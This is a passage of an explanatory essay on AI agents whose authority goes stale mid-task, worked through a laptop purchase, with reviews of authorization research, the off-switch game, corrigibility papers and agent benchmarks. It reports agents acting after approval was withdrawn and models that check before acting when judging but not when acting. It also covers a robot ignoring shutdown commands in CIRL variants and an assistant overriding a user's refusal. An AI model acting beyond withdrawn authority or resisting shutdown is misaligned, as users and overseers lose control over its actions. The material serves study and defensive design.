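| The user took $1,000 from an old invoice, and the ceiling from a finance form | Gap | Doubtful |
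| The user chose this supplier only because it was $50 cheaper than a rival at $1,050 | Gap | Has probably ended |

The third row is the instruction as the user first gave it. An 8% rise is far smaller than a doubling in the price of silver, and the total is under the only firm limit. A reasonable human buyer probably wouldn't conclude that the boss had stopped wanting the laptops. But the buyer would see that $3,200 is a lot to spend on an assumption and, under § 8.11, would tell the boss about the increase if there was time. In the last row, the price is still under the ceiling, but the user's reason for choosing the supplier no longer applies.

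The hiring freeze is an easier case. The user asked for 40 laptops because 40 people were joining, and nothing suggests that they wanted 40 if only 31 came. The agent's authority to buy the other nine ended at the latest when it read the new plan. The agent probably still has authority to buy 31, since the people still joining need laptops and the user's purpose hasn't otherwise changed. The main doubt is whether a firm that has just frozen hiring still wants to spend the money. The user's rule about buying 35 to 39 if stock is short doesn't help, because it concerns what the supplier can provide, not what the firm needs.

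### How far the standard fits software

The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a legal agent. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* says that only a person can be one, and that a computer program is its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other tool. DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that traded within fixed constraints. A modern agent can interpret a hiring plan, but that alone doesn't make it a legal person.

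Strictly, then, an instruction to software doesn't confer legal authority that could lapse under § 3.09. A firm whose AI agent orders 40 laptops after the freeze can't assume the supplier has to take nine back. Who pays for such mistakes is a separate question. The legal standard is still a useful description of how a well-designed agent should behave.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science and law both recognise the problem of under-specified instructions and have well-developed ideas about how to keep an agent doing what its principal wants. It finds computer science weaker than law on loyalty and on the third parties who deal with an agent. Kolt (2026) also draws on agency law, but warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

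The law can give human agents room for judgement partly because they have something to lose if they judge badly. A manager who buys a horse against orders may have to explain it to an angry owner and may lose the job. An AI agent has no such stake, so a user has reason to give it less room than a trusted employee, at least until it has a record of judging similar cases well.

### Permissions that outlive their reasons

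Computer systems usually enforce authority with an access token, a piece of data that a program presents to show that it has permission. A service that receives a valid token generally accepts the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as a job proceeds. A token may remain valid after the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. For example, a token issued on Monday for buying laptops, and valid until Friday, still works after Tuesday's hiring freeze.

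In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user hadn't seen. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. For instance, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it.

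The same paper tested how five models respond when authority changes during a task. The instructions allowed the agent to change a record only while the user's approval, and the conditions under which the user gave it, still held. Partway through, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received a notice of the change, in others it had a tool for checking the current status, and in the rest it had neither. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority, out of 36 runs unless marked otherwise.

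| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

(Anthropic's safety filter refused some of Claude Fable 5's requests, so its figures cover only the runs it answered.)

The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in many of those runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the 14 runs where ordinary tools could have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The notices worked very well for the three strongest models, which suggests that these models mostly failed to look for the change and rarely ignored it once they knew. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet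 5.5 did so in only 12.

Santos-Grueiro counts an action as unauthorised even if the agent couldn't have known that the approval was gone. Under the more lenient Restatement, a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. That rule protects human agents from blame for what they couldn't have known. Software doesn't need this protection, so a system can reasonably use the stricter standard, which protects the user.

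The proposed remedy is commit-time authorisation, in which the service that carries out the action, such as the supplier's checkout, checks the authority and acts in one indivisible step. The action goes through only if the approval is still valid and covers exactly this action, the facts behind the approval are still current, any earlier steps are complete, and nobody has cancelled the task. This closes the gap between checking and acting, which an agent alone can only shorten.

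A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose the user approves quote 7, for laptops at $1,000. The supplier replaces it with quote 8, at $1,080, which the user approves but later rejects. Nobody cancels the first approval. A system that checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether any approval names the current quote will buy the laptops at $1,080, because both are true. Commit-time authorisation blocks the purchase because no approval is both live and for the current quote.

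In tests, the check added less than a millisecond on average. In a set of coding tasks, the three strongest models tried to release software after the owner had secretly withdrawn permission. All 12 releases went through when the service checked only the files, but none did when it also checked the permission. After being refused, the agent published to a test site instead in 11 of 12 runs, as its instructions allowed.

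Checking authority is harder when two services each hold part of the evidence. For example, the user's firm may record approvals while the supplier takes orders. The firm's system can then issue a single-use reservation for one exact order, which the supplier's system uses up when it accepts the order. An unused reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the user withdraws the approval a second after the firm issues it. A short expiry limits this risk but makes slow orders more likely to fail.

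*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes numbering each state of an agent's authority. The number, called an epoch, goes up when the authority changes, and services reject permissions that carry an old one. The epoch stays the same if a review leaves the authority unchanged, so correcting a typo in the hiring plan needn't invalidate any permissions. A matching epoch doesn't prove that a particular approval still holds, so the system may have to check that separately.

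*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) considers work already in progress, because a prepared operation may still be able to finish after its token is cancelled. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) considers purchasing agents that share a limit. If two agents each see that the limit allows one more item, each may buy one, and together they exceed the limit. The system therefore has to check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in a single step.

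The agent may also change after it is authorized, by acquiring new skills, tools or memories. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when a permission should survive such changes, and propose a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority. The agent can earn more freedom below the ceiling by providing specified evidence, but nothing it produces can raise the ceiling. For example, a purchasing agent with a good record might earn the right to accept small price rises without asking, but the user's $45,000 limit would still apply.

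Surapani and colleagues list several defences against stale authority, including permissions tied to a single action, limits on the number of uses, and human confirmation of serious steps. But they warn that people who are asked for approval too often get tired of it and grant broad permissions that they never review. Such permissions are likely to go stale.

These systems also check only the facts they have been told to check. If the user's approval on Monday had included the condition "the hiring plan lists at least 40 new employees", the checkout could have refused the order on Wednesday. But the user would have had to foresee that the plan might change. When no listed condition covers a change, the agent still has to use judgement or go back to the user.

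Monday's payment mandate is for exactly 40 laptops, so on Wednesday it would still let the agent place the wrong order, for 40, but would block the correct one, for 31, until the user signed a new mandate.

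## Choosing whether to proceed, ask or search further

An agent that has authority to act can still ask the user first. If there were no hiring freeze and the firm needed all 40 laptops, the agent would probably have authority to order at $1,080 under the user's original instruction, which has no clause covering a price rise. Whether it should order without asking depends on how likely the user is to want the laptops at that price, and on how serious a mistake would be compared with the inconvenience of asking.

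### The value of asking

Let p be the chance that the user would still want the order after hearing the new price. Compared with not buying the laptops, buying them leaves the firm better off by G if the user would still want them, and worse off by L if not. Let c be the loss from asking, including the user's time and any harm from the delay.

An agent that proceeds gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise, so proceeding is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. An agent that asks buys only if the user says yes, but asking reduces the payoff by c whatever the answer, so asking is worth pG − c on average. Doing nothing is worth zero.

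Asking is better than proceeding when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss that the question prevents. It is better than doing nothing when c is less than pG, the average gain that the agent would otherwise give up. The agent should ask when both are true.

For the laptops, suppose p is 0.7, G is $2,000, L is $3,000 and c is $300. Proceeding is worth $1,400 − $900 = $500, and asking is worth $1,400 − $300 = $1,100. Asking is the best choice as long as c is below $900. If p were 0.95, c would have to be below $150, because asking would prevent a mistake in only one case in 20.

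| Chance that the user wants the order | Value of proceeding | Value of asking at $300 | Best choice | Most that asking can cost and still be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$2,500 | −$100 | Do nothing | $200 |
| 40% | −$1,000 | $500 | Ask | $800 |
| 70% | $500 | $1,100 | Ask | $900 |
| 95% | $1,750 | $1,600 | Proceed | $150 |

If a question costs $300, the agent should drop the order when p is below 15%, ask when p is between 15% and 90%, and order without asking when p is above 90%. A question is most valuable when p is 60%, where proceeding and doing nothing are equally good. It is then worth up to $1,200, so the agent should never ask if asking costs more than that.

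The formula somewhat understates the value of asking because it covers only yes-or-no answers. A user who hears the new price may have a better idea, such as buying fewer laptops. The answer may also save the agent from asking next time.

All this applies only to acts the agent may take on its own. If its authority has ended, as it has for the nine extra laptops after the hiring freeze, the agent can't proceed, however high p is. If pG is greater than c, it should ask. Otherwise, it should drop the purchase.

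### Irreversible acts and late answers

L is larger when an act is hard to undo. If the supplier takes back unwanted laptops for a fee of $10 each, a mistake costs $400 instead of $3,000. Proceeding is then worth $1,280, compared with $1,100 for asking, so the agent should place the order. It should also tell the user at once, so that the user can return the laptops before the right to do so expires.

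If the supplier engraves the laptops with the firm's name and accepts no returns, a mistake might cost $20,000. Even when the agent is nearly certain (p = 0.95), proceeding without asking would then lose $1,000 on average, so it is worth spending $300 to ask.

Delay mostly affects c. Of the $300, $20 might be for the user's time and $280 for a 20% chance that another customer buys the laptops before the user answers (20% of the $1,400 average gain). If the supplier agrees to hold the stock and price until Thursday noon, and this cuts the chance to 2%, asking the user costs $48 instead of $300, so a one-minute request to the supplier is worth $252.

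If the user is on a plane until after the deadline, asking is worth −$20, because it uses the user's time and achieves nothing. Proceeding is still worth $500 at p = 0.7, so the agent should order. At p = 0.5, proceeding is worth −$500, so the agent should let the order lapse. So being unable to reach the user is not in itself a reason to go ahead.

### When software should interrupt

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in its best guess, ask whether they wanted help, or do nothing.

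Horvitz gives each of these choices two values, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they don't. The expected value of each choice changes linearly with the probability that the user wants the service, and the program should make the choice with the highest expected value. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a needed action is better without a question first. Asking is therefore best when the probability falls between two thresholds, like the 15% and 90% for the laptops.

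The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted window is more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be surer before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so LookOut should act at a lower probability. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read a long message before LookOut offered to schedule anything, so the program waited longer when the message was longer. An agent buying laptops can likewise wait until the user is out of a meeting, if the supplier is holding the price.

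When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of choosing a day. Horvitz recommends taking smaller steps like this under uncertainty, because a smaller step taken correctly still helps the user and leaves less to undo. For the laptops, the agent might reserve them without buying them.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close the calendar in a second. Mistakes by agents that spend money or delete files can cause a much wider range of losses, so a fixed confidence threshold is a poor way to decide when to ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that weighs the expected benefit of each question against the effort it demands from the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36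 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

### The off-switch game

The same calculation appears in research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth zero.

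Suppose the human allows the action exactly when U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its next best choice, is then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) } ≥ 0.

The first term is the robot's average gain from waiting instead of switching off, and the second is the average loss it avoids by waiting instead of acting. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than switching off or acting. If the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both, even for a robot that is 99% sure the action is good.

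The laptop order is worth either $2,000, with probability 0.7, or −$3,000, with probability 0.3. Δ is the smaller of pG ($1,400) and (1 − p)L ($900), so it is $900, which is also the most worth paying to ask. The asking rule is the off-switch game with a charge for asking.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants and on the human judging well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, and makes them more often when little is at stake. Waiting then becomes less attractive as the robot grows more certain and the human less reliable. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

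### Replies that relax the assumptions

Users misread messages, approve things without thinking, or say yes to be agreeable. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a low rate of such errors can make asking worse than acting. In its example, an assistant is considering a hotel whose value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 40.5, because the assistant avoids the 10% of cases in which she would dislike the hotel. But if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

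The laptop agent can tolerate many more mistakes from the user because it is less confident. If the user answers wrongly with probability e, asking loses e × $1,400 from refusing a purchase they would want and e × $900 from approving one they wouldn't. The total loss is $2,300e, so the $600 advantage of asking disappears only when e reaches about 26%.

Neth also distinguishes learning Alice's answer from deferring to it. If the assistant could hear her answer and then decide for itself, asking would never make it worse off, as long as questions were free and it reasoned correctly. But when 2% of answers are wrong, it would book the hotel even after she said no, because it would think her refusal was probably a mistake. A purchasing agent shouldn't buy after a clear refusal from the user, whatever its estimate of p, because the refusal ends its authority to buy. It can still use the calculation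 to help decide whether to ask.

An agent's confidence may be mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens to the off-switch result when the robot's design contains mistakes. (In models of CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system learns what a person wants while helping them.) A robot that is wrongly certain of the user's wishes may treat an objection as the user's mistake. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of this work, suggests instead studying systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, even if their whole model of human values is wrong. A payment limit enforced by ordinary code protects a user in a similar way, because it holds however sure the agent is.

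In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax three assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational and that giving feedback takes no effort. When the game has more rounds, a robot may ignore a shutdown command after the human rejects its proposal, so that it can try something else. Adding a "wait" option fixes this, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the job. People also judge long plans less reliably than single actions, so a robot should ask about small steps, but this means more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug, which would be safe but almost useless. When answering questions takes effort, even an agent that cares only about the user's welfare will sometimes act without asking.

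The agent may also know things that the user doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but can see whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

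| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, without saying whether it is old or new, the user should agree only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So always asking isn't the best policy here, even though the user is perfectly rational.

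The assistant could solve the problem by telling her what it sees. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. An agent buying a laptop that asks "Shall I go ahead?" without mentioning the $1,080 gains much less from the answer than the formula would give.

### Looking for the answer before asking

The user's view may already be in writing. A budget note might approve laptops at up to $1,100, or an email about last year's order might show that the user accepted a similar price rise. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses an agent that is missing a fact it needs and can search for it, ask a person, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on it.

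Repeated searches become less promising, because each failure is evidence that the answer isn't there. Let r be the chance that the records contain it, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. With r = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, either the agent missed the answer (probability 0.30) or the records don't contain it (0.40). The chance that they do has fallen to 0.30/0.70, or 43%, and the next search has half that chance of success, 0.21. After a second failure, it is 0.14. In general, after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

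q(k) = rα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ).

The numerator is the chance that the answer is there, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that k searches all fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they miss it.

Suppose that each search through old emails costs $30 in computing and lost time. If asking the user costs $300, the first search saves $90 on average, the second $64, the third $41 and the fourth $24. The agent should then search up to three times before it asks, because a fourth search would cost more than it saves on average.

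Asking needn't end the search. In Wang and colleagues' model, a question stays open until the user is available, and the agent can withdraw it if it finds the answer first. An agent with no other work left has two thresholds, both numbers of failed searches. At one it asks, and at the other it stops searching while it waits for a reply. It should keep searching during the wait as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > s,

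where s is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the user's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the user is available in any period. The average wait is 1/a periods, so the bracket is what the agent saves by finding the answer itself.

With η and w at 1, a at 0.5, s at 0.1, and r and α unchanged, an agent waiting for a reply stops searching after five failures. The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty for sending the question, which the agent can avoid only before it asks. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask after three failures, and if it is 60, after six, so the threshold for asking can be lower or higher than the threshold for stopping.

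An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner. If it still has to compare warranty terms, for example, it can send its question and do the comparison while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, waiting only delays the task, so it has more reason to check the records first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the user has to answer a question rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added, even though the agent chooses the most efficient course in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the user's time.

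### Several agents with one user

A user may have several agents working at once, and a question from one can delay the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring the questions and answering the highest-scoring one first is always optimal if each score depends only on the task itself and on costs common to all the tasks. Such a score might combine a question's urgency with how likely the agent is to find the answer itself.

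The proof uses three tasks. Each period of delay costs 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A single search finds the answer with probability 0.75 for A, 0.10 for B and zero for C. The user is always available but can answer only one question per period. The table gives the lowest expected total cost for each choice of first question.

| Tasks waiting | User answers A first | User answers B first |
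|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only A and B are waiting, the user should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is also waiting, the user should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the user free to answer C in the next period. If the user answered A first, B and C would probably both still need answers. A score would have to rank A above B in the first case and B above A in the second, although neither task has changed.

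Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other because they share a user, then chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total cost. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18.2% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 30.6% lower than that of asking in random order.

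Most of this saving comes from weighing searching against asking the user for each task. Compared with a version that did only this, also accounting for the other tasks that share the same user saved a further 1.1% on average. This extra saving grew with the number of tasks, reaching 12.1% with 48.

The researchers also tried the method with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. When the user was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method saved an average of 11.2% compared with the version that ignored other tasks. The test used only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely. The agents made no mistakes and a script supplied correct answers, so the test measured only the timing of questions.

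The model also leaves out the option of acting on a guess, with which the laptop calculation began. An agent that can order, ask or search has to compare all three. With p = 0.95 and a question costing $300, it would never ask, because ordering on a guess loses only $150 on average. A search therefore can't save it the cost of a question, and is worth at most the $150 average loss it might prevent.

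### Where the probabilities come from

The user can give the agent rough figures for G, L and c, such as "a week's delay costs us about $2,000." The agent has to estimate p itself, and its estimates need to be calibrated, so that when it says 70%, it is right about 70% of the time.

Agents have been overconfident on a related task, predicting whether their own code works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models how likely their solutions to 100 software tasks were to work. GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average of 73% and succeeded on 35%. Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% and succeeded on 27%. These models are now several versions old, and predicting whether a user would approve a purchase is a different task. But an agent can't test what a user wants by running code, so there is little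 reason to expect its estimates of approval to be better.

An error in p is harmless if it doesn't change the agent's choice. With a $300 question, the agent asks at any estimate between 15% and 90%, so an estimate of 85% when the true figure is 70% still leads it to ask, which is the right choice. If it estimates 95% instead, it places the order and loses an average of $600 compared with asking. If the true figure is only 40%, the same mistake costs $1,500. Overconfidence is therefore most harmful when it pushes the estimate above the upper threshold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about errors in both directions, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little.

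Adjusting an agent's estimates of its chance of success to match its record can make them correct on average. Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the model could barely tell its successes from its failures. When a success was compared with a failure, the success had the higher estimate only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An agent whose estimates are correct on average but much the same for every case will ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing.

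Looking at how the agent worked, as well as at its stated confidence, may give better estimates. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on signals from an agent's whole run. On eight benchmarks, the model improved calibration and was better at separating successes from failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the estimate should be of whether the task will eventually succeed, since several next steps may be acceptable. For the laptops, success would have to mean that the user is content with the purchase, which the agent can learn only from the user.

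An agent needs time to learn p, the probability that a user would approve a price rise. If the user has approved 14 of 20 similar rises, the best estimate of p is 0.7, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent learns less from orders it placed without asking, because a user who didn't complain may not have noticed the price.

LookOut's users could skip the estimates and set the two thresholds themselves. A laptop buyer can do the same by setting a price limit. A user who lets the agent pay up to $1,100 per laptop without asking has already decided when the agent should ask, so the agent only has to check the quoted price against that limit.

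## Putting the question to the user

The firm now needs 31 laptops, but Monday's payment mandate is for 40. So the agent has to write to the user, who is busy and may read only one message before the deadline.

### Permission and missing facts

An agent asks for permission when it knows what it would do but not whether it's allowed to, as in "May I pay $1,150 each?" It asks for a missing fact when it can't do the job without one, as in "Which office should the laptops go to?"

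The agent may be able to find a fact without the user, for instance by looking up the delivery address on the last order. But permission has to come from the user or someone the user has put in charge, and a fact doesn't imply it. A user who mentions that the Leeds office is short of six laptops hasn't told the agent to buy them.

A plain "yes" answers a request for permission but not a request for information. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this by replying "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever an agent stopped to ask. Agents acted after 97.5% of these replies (117 of 120) when they had simply asked for permission, 75.0% when they had mixed a request for permission with a request for information, 65.0% when they had offered alternatives, and 33.3% when they had asked about timing. When agents didn't act after these other kinds of question, it was because "yes" didn't answer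 what they had asked, so a real user would have had to write again.

### What the message should contain

A user who gets a question on Wednesday may not remember what they wrote on Monday. The agent should therefore explain what has changed and what the instruction assumed. It should then give the options with their costs, the deadline, and what it will do if it hears nothing. For the laptops, it could write:

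> Should I order 31 laptops, 40 or none? I need your answer by 11 a.m. on Thursday. On Monday you asked for 40 by Friday, at about $1,000 each. The hiring plan listed 40 new employees then, but it has listed 31 since Tuesday's freeze. The supplier's price is now $1,080 each, including tax and delivery. I can (A) buy 31 for $33,480, (B) buy 40 for $43,200, which would leave nine spare, or (C) buy none for now, in which case new employees may start without a laptop and the price may change. With A or B, the laptops would arrive on Friday. If you choose A, I'll also need you to sign the new payment mandate below, because Monday's covers exactly 40. The supplier is holding 40 laptops at this price until noon on Thursday. I haven't ordered anything. If I don't hear from you, I'll let the hold lapse, and no laptops will arrive on Friday.

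The user can answer with one letter. Because the message gives the reason for the change, the user can also correct it. If the freeze doesn't apply to six contractors, the user can reply "37". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends offering a "modify" button beside "approve" and "reject", and showing how hard the action would be to undo.

The deadline is an hour before the supplier's, which leaves time to repeat the checks on stock and headcount before ordering. The message doesn't recommend an option. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also kept the prompts in its experiment neutral. A recommendation would save some users time, but it makes it easier to agree without thinking.

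In many products, the question takes much less thought to write. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the default settings of Manus, another agent product, show little more than "Allow this action?" A user who saw that question on Wednesday would probably click "yes" and get 40 laptops.

### Judging when to ask

DelegationBench consists of 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model has to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios.

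Most of the scenarios come in 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared out of a folder, and the agent would move a file to the trash in one scenario and delete it permanently in the other. Other pairs vary how much is at stake, who will see the result, or whether the user asked for the action at all. A model that takes these features into account should choose differently in the two scenarios of a pair.

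Pochampally ran each of ten models five times on every scenario. The table shows each model's agreement with the students' majority label and the share of pairs in which it became less willing to act when the feature changed. It also shows how often each model asked for permission on the 48 scenarios that the study used in two forms. In one form the model judged a proposed action, and in the other it received the scenario as a task and had to act with simulated tools.

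| Model | Agreement with the students | Pairs in which it responded | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 56.3% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 62.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 64.6% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
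| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 64.6% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 56.3% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. The model that agreed best with the students, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. So an agent that says in a chat that it would check before deleting a file may well delete it without checking. The study can't establish why, because the two forms differ in several ways. When acting, a model has to come up with the action itself, and the task doesn't mention permission.

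High agreement can also come from a crude method. Pochampally wrote a rule based only on keywords. Under this rule, an agent asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases that might signal missing information, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its choice changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, so comparing its score with the models' isn't fair. Still, the result shows that a good score needn't mean that a model responds to what matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for instance, didn't change its behaviour in any of the 12 pairs that raised the stakes.

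The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair, the agent considers moving a meeting to 3 p.m. after the user has either requested the move or only asked it to look for conflicts and report them. Across such pairs, the models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the action went beyond the request. The share of students' votes for acting fell much less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 pairs most students would still have acted. They treated the scope of a request as a matter of judgement. The models' stricter approach is probably safer for purchases, but an assistant that finds a calendar conflict and won't fix it will annoy some users.

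Pochampally also put the same question in five equivalent ways. Depending on the wording, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting shifted by as much as 52.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's by no more than 4.2. A provider that rewrites an agent's built-in instructions could therefore unintentionally change how often the agent asks the user.

Written rules removed most of these problems. Three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% on further tests in which a stated policy determined the right choice, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. This is good evidence for the written price limit in the laptop order, but no such rule covered the hiring freeze.

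The human labels are a weak standard. The three students all gave the same label to only 79 of the 156 scenarios, and all three disagreed on seven. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student 77.9% of the time and with another 52.7%. The scenarios are also short and invented, and 13 of the 24 pairs meant to vary the stakes or reversibility also changed something else. The drop in asking doesn't depend on the labels, so that finding is more reliable than the ranking of the models. All ten models are older or smaller than the best models of December 2026.

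### Gaps that don't stop the work

An agent has an obvious reason to ask the user a question when it can't continue without the answer, but recent tests suggest that agents often don't notice the question when they could finish the job without asking.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5.8% when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.9% when they were missing.

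Agents with unclear constraints finished the work almost as often as agents with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because the researchers scored agents against rules even when those rules were missing from the instructions. The ambiguous versions are a fairer test because the agent had some warning. In those, 46.6% of runs complied, compared with 98.7% with full instructions.

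Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every question had received a complete answer. Success would have risen by 24 points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when constraints were missing, because the agents had asked so few questions. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, while those in the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%.

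The laptop order has gaps of both kinds. A missing delivery address stops the agent at the checkout. An outdated headcount doesn't stop anything.

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday errands on a simulated iPhone. Their 130 tasks leave out details that the agent must infer from a log of the user's past activity or get by asking a simulated user. The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but completed only 47.7% of tasks as the user wanted. It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user knew, and the others asked for fewer. The agents' questions were nearly always clear and answerable, so the problem was that they often didn't ask. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered asking in its written reasoning but then decided to guess.

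Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred item was unavailable, presumably because the obstacle was obvious. But they still went wrong in three ways, and Ning and colleagues give an example of each.

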